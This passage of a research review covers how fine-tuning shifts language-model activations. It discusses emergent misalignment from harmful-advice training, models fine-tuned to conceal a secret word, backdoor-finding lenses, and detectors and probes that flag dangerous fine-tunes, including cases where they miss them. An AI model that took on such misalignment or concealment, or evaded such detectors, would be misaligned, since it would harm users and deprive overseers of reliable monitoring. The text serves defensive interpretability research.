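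The standard for a grade of 2 is also lenient. For false facts, the agent only had to name the topic, such as cake baking. For harmful advice, it had to identify the subject or recognize that the advice was bad. But the agents without the lens faced the same standard and met it less than half as often.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, by a second team, reran the test on three harmful-advice fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and got a similar result. The agent with the lens averaged 3.55 without asking any questions, while an agent allowed five questions but no access to activations averaged 1.80.

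The trace also appears in the model's output. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens and finds this trace of the fine-tuning data even on unrelated text.

### Overfitting to a constant theme

The researchers suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always representing cakes. In the earlier single-layer calculation, this would be a constant shift in a direction with a recognisable meaning.

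The replacement experiment described earlier tests whether the shift helps on the fine-tuning data. Its formula is

h̃ = P h_0 + (I − P) h_i, with P = δδᵀ / |δ|²

P keeps the part of a vector along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. If δ lies along the first axis, h_0 is (1, 2) and h_i is (4, 3), then h̃ is (1, 3). The causal effect is the loss with h̃ minus the loss with h_i, so a positive value means the shift was lowering the loss.

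The effect was positive on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, and negative on ordinary web text in two of them. For comparison, the team used 64 directions, each the difference between the starting model's activations on two random chat tokens. A random vector would have been too easy a comparison, since the model might hardly respond to it. Replacing activations along the 64 directions generally had little effect, but it did more damage in Gemma 3 1B, whose activations had moved further during training. That model's result on web text is therefore hard to interpret.

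The projection removes the shared and specific components together, so the test can't show which of them helps. Learning the documents' format would also lower the loss on fine-tuning data, even if the format had nothing to do with cakes.

The results of changing the training data fit the overfitting explanation better. Adding even a little unrelated text weakened the trace, and when the team mixed in as much web text as fine-tuning text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as fine-tuning text, replacing the shift raised the loss on fine-tuning documents only about half as much as before. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace, but the model then learned the false facts less well.

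Blocking the trace directly was less effective. When the team repeated some fine-tunes while removing the five mean-shift directions from the middle layer throughout training, much of the trace remained. Apparently, training can encode the same theme along other directions or in other layers.

A fine-tune that leaves a faint trace can still have a strong effect on behaviour. Mixing ordinary chats into the harmful-advice data weakened the trace, but the models still became broadly misaligned. The subject of the advice affected the rate of misalignment much more than the mixing did.

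### Broad fine-tuning leaves little to read

The team found almost nothing with the lens after chat tuning, which covers many subjects. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models, using a public chat dataset in place of the developers' unpublished data. The results were no more relevant to chat tuning than those from ordinary activations, apart from seven Chinese phrases at one position in one model.

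Fine-tuning on a broad domain gave intermediate results. In three image-text models trained on biomedical, food or satellite images, the trace almost disappeared. But an agent that saw only the lens results still did better than one that could ask 50 questions but not see those results.

A large activation shift can still be unreadable. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) measures clear activation differences in all 12 domain-tuned image-text models it examines, mostly at the start of the assistant's response. Chat tuning likewise changes a model's behaviour greatly but leaves no obvious theme in the lens readout. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence against a shared component.

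In the false-fact models, full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA. More generally, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how such models are trained strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret them.

### How a trace can be readable beside a larger shared component

These results may seem to conflict with the evidence that unrelated fine-tunes shift activations the same way. But a token readout can pick out the specific component even when it is the shorter vector. If u is a token's direction in the logit lens, scaled to length 1, then leaving normalisation aside, the token's score is

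u · δ = u · c + u · s

In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.8, the shared component c has length 2 and the specific component s has length 1, in 4,096 dimensions. If the token "cake" has a cosine of 0.3 with s and is unrelated to c, its score is about 0.3. An unrelated token typically scores about 0.035 above or below zero, and the highest of 100,000 such tokens scores about 0.15. "Cake" therefore ranks first, even though c makes up 80% of the shift's squared length.

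Even if c were four times as long as s, which would give the two fine-tunes a cosine of 0.94, "cake" would score about as high as the top unrelated token. The readout fails more easily if c points towards particular tokens, because those tokens could fill the top of the list.

Steering can work for the same reason. The specific component can change the subject of an answer while the shared one changes its style or has little visible effect. But the shared component uses up part of the steering strength. If the shared component has length 2 and the specific one has length 1, the specific one is only 45% as long as the steering vector, so steering with it alone might change the subject more before the text became incoherent.

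Later layers can also change the relative sizes of the two components. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which adapts the method to find hidden backdoors, multiplies the shift by a matrix J to approximate the shift's effect on the final activation. If J amplifies s more than c, s could dominate the output even if it looks minor in the middle layer.

One experiment with the Activation Difference Lens comes close to testing this explanation. The researchers compared false-fact fine-tunes of two chat models with the original pretrained models instead of the chat models. Each difference then included the whole shift from post-training, p, as well as the shift from the fine-tune:

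h_i − h_pretrained = p + δ_i

For fine-tunes of the same chat model, p adds the same large vector to every shift. The trace became fainter, but the agent's grades didn't differ significantly from those in the original comparison. So across five fine-tunes on each model, a large shared vector didn't hide the vector specific to each fine-tune. The component that separate fine-tunes share could still interfere more than p does, for example if it points strongly towards particular tokens.

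*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* examines 20 fine-tunes of each of four models, all trained on the same guessing game but with different secret words. It feeds the activation shifts into a "verbaliser", a network that describes an activation vector in ordinary language. The descriptions mentioned both the secret word, specific to one fine-tune, and the concealment, common to all 20, mostly at different token positions.

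The secret words came up most often at positions before the user's message. Activations there can't depend on the message, because the model computes them only from the tokens up to that point. The trace therefore appears even without a prompt that hints at the word.

The team also checked whether the verbaliser simply favoured certain words. For most fine-tunes, the secret word appeared considerably more often in descriptions of that model than in descriptions of the others. The main exception was "book", which appeared in descriptions of nearly every model. After the verbaliser was trained further, including on six of the game fine-tunes, the correct word appeared in 35.8% of its descriptions of seven unseen fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, up from 9.2%. The other models' words mostly appeared less than 2% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate for the correct word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

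No published study appears to have subtracted the average over fine-tunes before using the lens. If the specific component carries the theme, the lens should still show it after the subtraction, perhaps more clearly. The false-fact models would suit this test because each starting model has five fine-tunes, on topics ranging from cake baking to Roman concrete. Subtracting the average from the cake model's shift would leave 80% of its own specific component minus 20% of each of the other four, so the cake theme should still dominate. The subtraction would also remove the effect of anything the synthetic documents have in common, including their format.

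### When neutral prompts carry no task content

Some narrow fine-tunes leave no readable theme on unrelated text. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) examined three fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B whose narrow training led to broader misbehaviour. They measured each model's mean shift on neutral instructions at the last token before the answer, then applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 40 and counted theme words among the top 100 tokens.

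They also added the shifts to the fine-tuned models' activations and asked 12 questions about unusual behaviour. The table's last column shows how this changed the share of questions for which at least one answer described the real behaviour.

| Training data | Theme words in the top 100 | Examples of top tokens | Change in correct self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former German city names in answer to numbers | 12 | "Germany", "Deutschland" | +0.25 |
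| Recipes, with poison in some fish dishes | 0 | "Here", "Sure" | −0.58 |
| Confidently false answers to trivia questions | 0 | "Certainly", "Interesting" | −0.08 |

Only the German-cities shift reflected the content of its task. The recipe result is a problem for the constant-theme explanation because every training example was a recipe, yet neither "recipe" nor "ingredient" appeared, though both were on the word list. When the researchers measured that model's shift on its own training prompts, they found ten theme words, so the lens could detect the theme when it was present. The result for false answers is less informative because falsehoods have no distinctive vocabulary.

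Kutsyk and Zieliński's choice of where to measure the shift may explain part of the difference from the earlier findings. Changes in how answers begin, typically with words like "Here", "Sure" or "Certainly", should show up at the last token before the answer. These changes may contribute to the shared component, although Kutsyk and Zieliński don't report cosines between the three shifts. The steering results are also rough, because a change of 0.25 amounts to three questions.

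Their work also shows a drawback of correcting with neutral text. Their method for making a model describe its own behaviour normally subtracts the fine-tuned model's activations on neutral prompts from those on its training prompts. This removes the component shared across fine-tunes, but also any component specific to this one that is present on all texts. For German cities, this removed part of the signal they wanted, so they subtracted the starting model's activations on neutral prompts instead. Subtracting an average over several fine-tunes would avoid this problem, because it removes mainly what the fine-tunes have in common.

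Shifts are larger when the text matches the training data. For the guessing-game models, the three- to fivefold difference mentioned earlier is in squared distance, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* measures after rescaling all activations to the same length. The shifts themselves differ in length by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.3, so those on neutral prompts are still around half as long as those on game prompts. These figures don't show whether the two point in the same direction.

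### Training objectives in adapter weights

Researchers can also identify a fine-tune's objective from its weights, without any text. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) compared 38 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Ten came from ordinary training on good answers. Most of the others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Paul swapped the preferences so that the models learned to favour either more harmful or less helpful answers.

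For each layer, he measured the update's size, how evenly its strength was spread across directions, and how well those directions matched those of the average ordinary adapter. A simple classifier using these measures separated every pair of adapter types with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

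The classifier may distinguish ordinary from DPO adapters only by detecting the training method. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful DPO adapters is better because both groups were trained with the same method and settings, but its test set had only five adapters. All the DPO runs also used 200 examples and the same random seed, and those with the same objective differed mainly in how long they trained. If they used the same 200 examples, they were close to snapshots of one run, and the classifier may have detected the run instead of the objective.

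Paul also ran PCA on the DPO updates. The first component explained 20.6% of the variance, separated the two objectives perfectly, and was almost unrelated to training length. Since PCA normally subtracts the average first, the two objectives could still share a large update.

The classifier failed on adapters that Paul built without training, by writing steering directions into the LoRA matrices. It rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. These adapters also left the model unable to write coherent text, so the failure may reflect broken adapters more than a general difference between training methods. Even so, a detector calibrated on one method can be consistently wrong about another.

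Identifying a model's training objective also doesn't show how the model will behave. The classifier flagged both kinds of DPO adapter, but only the models trained to prefer harmful answers became much more likely to follow harmful instructions. They complied with 26.6% of them on average, compared with 15.3% for the models trained to be unhelpful and 11.2% for the ordinary fine-tunes.

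## Controls for attributing a behaviour to a specific fine-tune

Two misaligned fine-tunes can have similar mean shifts without having learned the same misaligned character, because most of each shift may be shared by all fine-tunes of the starting model. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, see it become broadly misaligned, and take its mean shift as a "misalignment direction". If the shared component has length 3 and each specific component has length 1, that direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the mean shift from a fine-tune on risky financial advice, and also with the mean shift from a fine-tune on arithmetic.

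To attribute a behaviour to one fine-tune, researchers have to compare that fine-tune with others that don't show the behaviour. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because several teams have trained such controls.

### A direction that transfers between misaligned models

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that separate misaligned fine-tunes have similar activation directions. Soligo's team took a direction from a copy of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice. Removing it from the activations of a copy trained on reckless extreme sports advice reduced that copy's rate of misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

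They didn't use the mean shift. They recorded the misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Written with the earlier decomposition, that difference is

v_i = [h_0(mis) − h_0(al)] + [r_i(mis) − r_i(al)]

where each term is an average over the misaligned or the aligned answers. The components c and s_i drop out because fine-tuning adds them to both sets of answers. But the first bracket, which captures how the starting model already distinguishes the two sets, is the same for every fine-tune. So even this direction could transfer between models without either fine-tune having created it. The ablation shows that the sports model relies on the direction when it misbehaves, and the researchers themselves inferred that such directions already exist in the chat model.

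A rank-1 LoRA on a single matrix adds multiples of one fixed vector to that matrix's output. One such adapter was enough to make the model misaligned, but its vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer, about three standard deviations from the zero expected for random vectors in 5,120 dimensions. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing that direction from the residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%.

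The two vectors had more similar effects in later layers. Steering with each one separately produced changes in later activations with a cosine of 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. The random-vector control shows that later layers don't make just any two disturbances this similar. It doesn't rule out a shared effect of training, because a random vector contains almost none of the shared component, while a vector trained on arithmetic might contain a lot. A rank-1 adapter trained on harmless answers would have been a better comparison.

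Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared parts of the model instead of shared directions. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how far each head's fine-tuned output moved the starting model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas three random sets of five would almost never share even one head.

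They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the starting model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the figures are averages over ten random sets. So the selected heads matter for misalignment, although the test used only nine prompts. It's less clear that the overlap between copies is specific to harmful training, because all three directions came from the same pairs of answers, written by the medical model. Using the same answers makes the directions more alike through the first bracketed term above.

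The benign control is weak, as Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge. Replacing the medical model's five heads in a copy trained on good medical advice hardly changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers, but that copy had little misalignment to remove. Ranking the benign copy's own heads would be more informative. If the same three ranked highest, they would be heads that fine-tuning changes in general.

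### What random directions can and can't rule out

Steering experiments usually use random directions as the control. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* how much the result depends on the kind of randomness. They averaged activation differences over 128 pairs of examples to build a direction in Qwen3-14B that makes the model less sycophantic. They compared it with three types of control, scaling every direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Steering with the real direction moved the behaviour score by 4.23.

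| Control direction | Spread of cosines with the real direction | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Same pairs, with signs flipped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The first control is easy to beat because its directions are nearly perpendicular to anything of interest. The third is much harder to beat, but its sign-flipped directions often contain much of the direction being tested. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with that direction, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8. The team recommends publishing these cosines alongside the test result.

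Averaging can also make random controls look weaker than they are. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 for real steering directions and close to zero for controls that match the vector's length, shuffle the labels, or match the disruption to unrelated prompts. But random directions push a behaviour up about as often as down, so their average would be near zero even if individual directions had large effects, which makes the spread of effects more useful than the average.

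A fairer random direction should also resemble a real change in activations. In 2024, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* proposed using the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same covariance as real activations. These differences tend to lie along directions in which activations normally vary, so they account for some of the outlier coordinates discussed earlier.

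In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the persona directions throughout a harmful fine-tune prevented broad misalignment, while removing random directions left the misalignment rate at 99% of its usual level. However, the random directions didn't match the persona directions' share of the activations in this ablation or the paper's other one.

Removing the persona directions might have prevented misalignment simply by disrupting the assistant character, because those directions had an average cosine of 0.565 with the model's assistant direction. But the intervention still kept misalignment at 0% after the overlap with the assistant direction was removed. According to the paper, a general improvement in alignment would produce the same result as blocking a route to misalignment.

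### Matched benign controls

Nghiem and colleagues used a matched control to separate the effect of harmful answers from that of fine-tuning in general. They took 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, paired with answers that endorse recklessness, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained all four of their models on each set of answers, with three random seeds. The table compares the lengths of the shifts in the seven-trait space. The figures for Mistral and Gemma are estimates from the published confidence intervals.

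| Model | Benign shift as a share of harmful shift | Misaligned answers after harmful training | Misaligned answers after benign training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 72% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 7.4% | 0.46% |
| Mistral 7B | about 36% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 31% | 21.7% | 0% |

LLaMA moved almost three quarters as far without giving any misaligned answers in the test. Both kinds of training moved the models along the dominant axis, so movement along it is poor evidence of misalignment. Comparing the two removes the effects of the prompts and training settings, though the two sets of answers may also differ in style or length.

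The team's detectors also show this problem. For each model, they trained a detector to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the activation shift, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets. They counted the 217 checkpoints with more than 6% misaligned answers as dangerous.

| Information given to the detector | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
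|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Distance along the dominant axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the full activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Position along an "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Two LLaMA runs had moved about equally far along the dominant axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Readings of the other traits helped distinguish them. Monitoring seven traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the advantage doesn't come just from measuring seven traits.

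Detection accuracy depends on the type of detector. The best detector was a random forest, which can combine readings of the seven traits nonlinearly. A linear detector using the same traits missed 16.6% of harmful checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones. The information specific to harmful training evidently involves more than how far the model moves along one extra direction.

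The detector also needs an aligned starting model and suitable training examples. It never raised an alarm when the starting model was already misaligned, because it measures movement from that model. It missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when both the harmful-advice datasets and extreme sports were removed from its training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide broader evidence from behaviour. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and on a benign control for each. They then measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. If a behaviour's rate is r before training and r′ after it, its score is

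Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. The average was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after benign training.

Training Ministral 3 14B on secure code as a control gave a score of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control whose prompts differed from those of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues treat it as a possible confound, since training on code in general may have caused some of the change.

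A control can also move a model away from the behaviour. Relative to the starting model, deception scored 0.429 after harmful training but −0.114 after benign training, so subtracting the control raises the apparent effect to 0.543. About a fifth of that difference comes from benign answers making the models less deceptive. Researchers should therefore report both changes as well as the difference between them.

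### Subtracting the controls' mean shift

Benign controls can also isolate what is specific to a harmful fine-tune. Let δ be the harmful fine-tune's mean shift and δ̄ the average mean shift of n controls. Since all of them contain the shared component,

δ − δ̄ = (c + s) − (c + s̄) = s − s̄

where s is the harmful fine-tune's specific component and s̄ is the average of the controls' specific components. If these components have length 1 and are perpendicular, s̄ has a squared length of 1/n, and the cosine between the remainder and s is

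cos(δ − δ̄, s) = 1 / √(1 + 1/n)

Suppose each fine-tune shifts activations by a shared component of length 3 plus its own specific component of length 1, with all components orthogonal. The raw shift of the fine-tune under study then has a cosine of only 1/√10, or 0.32, with its specific component s. Subtracting the shift of one control fine-tune raises the cosine to 0.71. Subtracting the mean shift of three controls raises it to 0.87, and using ten controls raises it to 0.95.

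Using the same controls for two harmful fine-tunes makes their remainders look related, because both contain −s̄. With n controls, the remainders have a cosine of 1/(n + 1) even when their specific components have nothing in common, which is 0.09 for ten controls and 0.5 for one. Giving each harmful fine-tune its own set of controls avoids the problem.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this approach, with one matched control per harmful fine-tune. It builds on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls misalignment. Vetter's team instead compared copies trained on harmful and harmless medical, legal or security advice. Comparing against a matched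 control removes the effects of the advice's subject as well as the shared component, whereas a control trained on arithmetic can't remove the subject's effects.

Even after this subtraction, most of the 200 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest activation changes, up or down, had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts or conversations. The researchers chose about 30 plausible features per model and steered the benign models with them. Only 20% of these features caused misalignment, and a feature's rank by activation change didn't predict how much it caused. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from harmful fine-tuning.

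They also used a demanding control for the steering, testing 50 random features per model from the same pool of strongly changed features. In the three models for which they give figures, the average rate of misaligned answers at the best steering strength was 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. A large change relative to a benign control is therefore not enough to identify a feature as a cause, and steering is needed to confirm that it is one.

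A full test would combine these methods:

1. Train about ten benign controls from the same starting model with the same settings. Include harmless answers to the harmful fine-tune's prompts as well as unrelated subjects, and test every control for the behaviour.
2. Measure all mean shifts on the same neutral texts, and report the cosines between the harmful fine-tune and each control before subtracting anything.
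3. Subtract the controls' average. Steer the starting model with the remainder, and separately with the controls' average. If the remainder is responsible for the behaviour, it should produce the behaviour and the average shouldn't.
4. Remove the remainder from the harmful model's activations and check whether the behaviour declines while general ability stays the same.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with null directions that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

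The controls can also supply good null directions. Researchers can treat each control as if it were the harmful fine-tune and subtract the average of the other nine. Under the assumptions above, the resulting directions are perpendicular to the harmful remainder, so they avoid the problem with sign-flipped directions. But ten controls give only ten such directions, so the harmful remainder would beat all of them by chance one time in 11.

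### When subtraction removes too much or too little

Subtracting the controls' shared shift, c, removes the signal if the controls also acquire the behaviour. If all ten controls made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, c would include the direction responsible, and the remainder would lack it. The fine-tune under study would still cause the behaviour, but so would almost any other. The controls therefore need behavioural tests before the subtraction.

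Training on benign control data can plausibly weaken a model's safety. The secure-code model may be one example, and benign chat data raised the relative probability of misaligned answers at the first training step. Zhang and colleagues suspect that narrow training on safe answers could also weaken safety if the model learns ways of refusing that suit only one subject.

Subtraction can also remove too little if the harmful fine-tune moves further along the shared direction than the controls do. If it moves 4.2 and the controls move 3, subtraction leaves 1.2 along the shared direction. That is larger than the specific component, and the remainder's cosine with s falls from 0.95 to 0.63. This is a realistic concern because Nghiem and colleagues found that harmful training usually moved models further along the dominant axis.

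Removing everything along the direction of the controls' average, instead of subtracting the average, raises the cosine in this example to 0.92, but it also removes any real effect of moving further in that direction. Steering the starting model in that direction, as far as the harmful fine-tune moved along it, would show whether the extra movement causes the behaviour.

Subtracting activation shifts on other inputs isolates what is specific to one kind of input, rather than to one fine-tune. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured how activations on harmful requests shifted between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models, then subtracted each model's average shift on harmless questions. The subtraction raised the cosine between the shifts' strongest direction and the refusal direction from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. The refusal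 direction is the one along which the tuned model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.

The result shows how a large common shift can hide a specific one, but part of the improvement follows from how the quantities are defined. If A is the tuned model's average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, and B is the pretrained model's, then the average corrected shift is A − B. The refusal direction is A, so the two will be similar unless B is large or closely resembles A.

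This method would also be unsuitable for emergent misalignment. Subtracting a fine-tune's own shift on other inputs removes s_i as well as c, and misalignment that appears across unrelated prompts may lie mostly in s_i.

Nakamura's ablations also confirm that researchers need to test directions by their effects. Removing the three strongest directions of the shift, calculated before subtracting harmless questions, reduced Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate from 99% to zero, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 97% to 80%. In Llama, removing the second-strongest direction alone had almost no effect.

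### Trained probes

A trained probe can separate models whose mean shifts look almost alike. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which direction best distinguishes two sets of activations. Unlike a difference of means, it gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot from text to text.

Suppose harmful and benign fine-tunes differ on average by 3 on one coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 10 across texts, and by 1 on another, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means, (3, 1), points mainly along the first coordinate. A standard linear classifier divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.03, 4) and points almost entirely along the second. The second coordinate distinguishes the two groups much better, because their means are two standard deviations apart on it, compared with 0.3 on the first.

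Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report this contrast between mean differences and probes in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They gave five models pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "Your answer will be scored for correctness" and "A friend is asking you this casually". The six sets of pairs covered subjects such as evaluation, risk and audience expertise. A single principal component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance among the six mean differences. But the cosines between the six trained probes were at most 0.25, and averaged below 0.06.

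The researchers attribute the dominant component to a general signal that the prompt has changed. But both prompts in each pair have an added framing, so much of that signal should cancel. One mean difference that is much longer than the others could produce the same PCA result. The comparison also uses different prompts on one model rather than different fine-tunes, so it suggests a method but doesn't test it on shared activation shifts.

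Nearly perpendicular probes aren't strong evidence of separate concepts, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the probe for one of the six contrasts did no better than chance, but its direction was still almost perpendicular to the others.

Even an accurate probe may not find a direction that affects behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, Li and colleagues' probe detected the intended audience with 99% accuracy, but steering along its direction hardly changed the answers. A probe for a harmful fine-tune would need the same steering and ablation tests as a subtracted mean shift.

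A probe for detecting harmful fine-tuning would need testing on fine-tunes that weren't used to train it. If it were trained on one harmful model and ten controls, it could learn to recognise that particular model, including accidental effects of its random seed. Testing it on new texts from the same models wouldn't reveal the mistake. Researchers should train the probe on several harmful and benign fine-tunes, then test it on others with different subjects and seeds.
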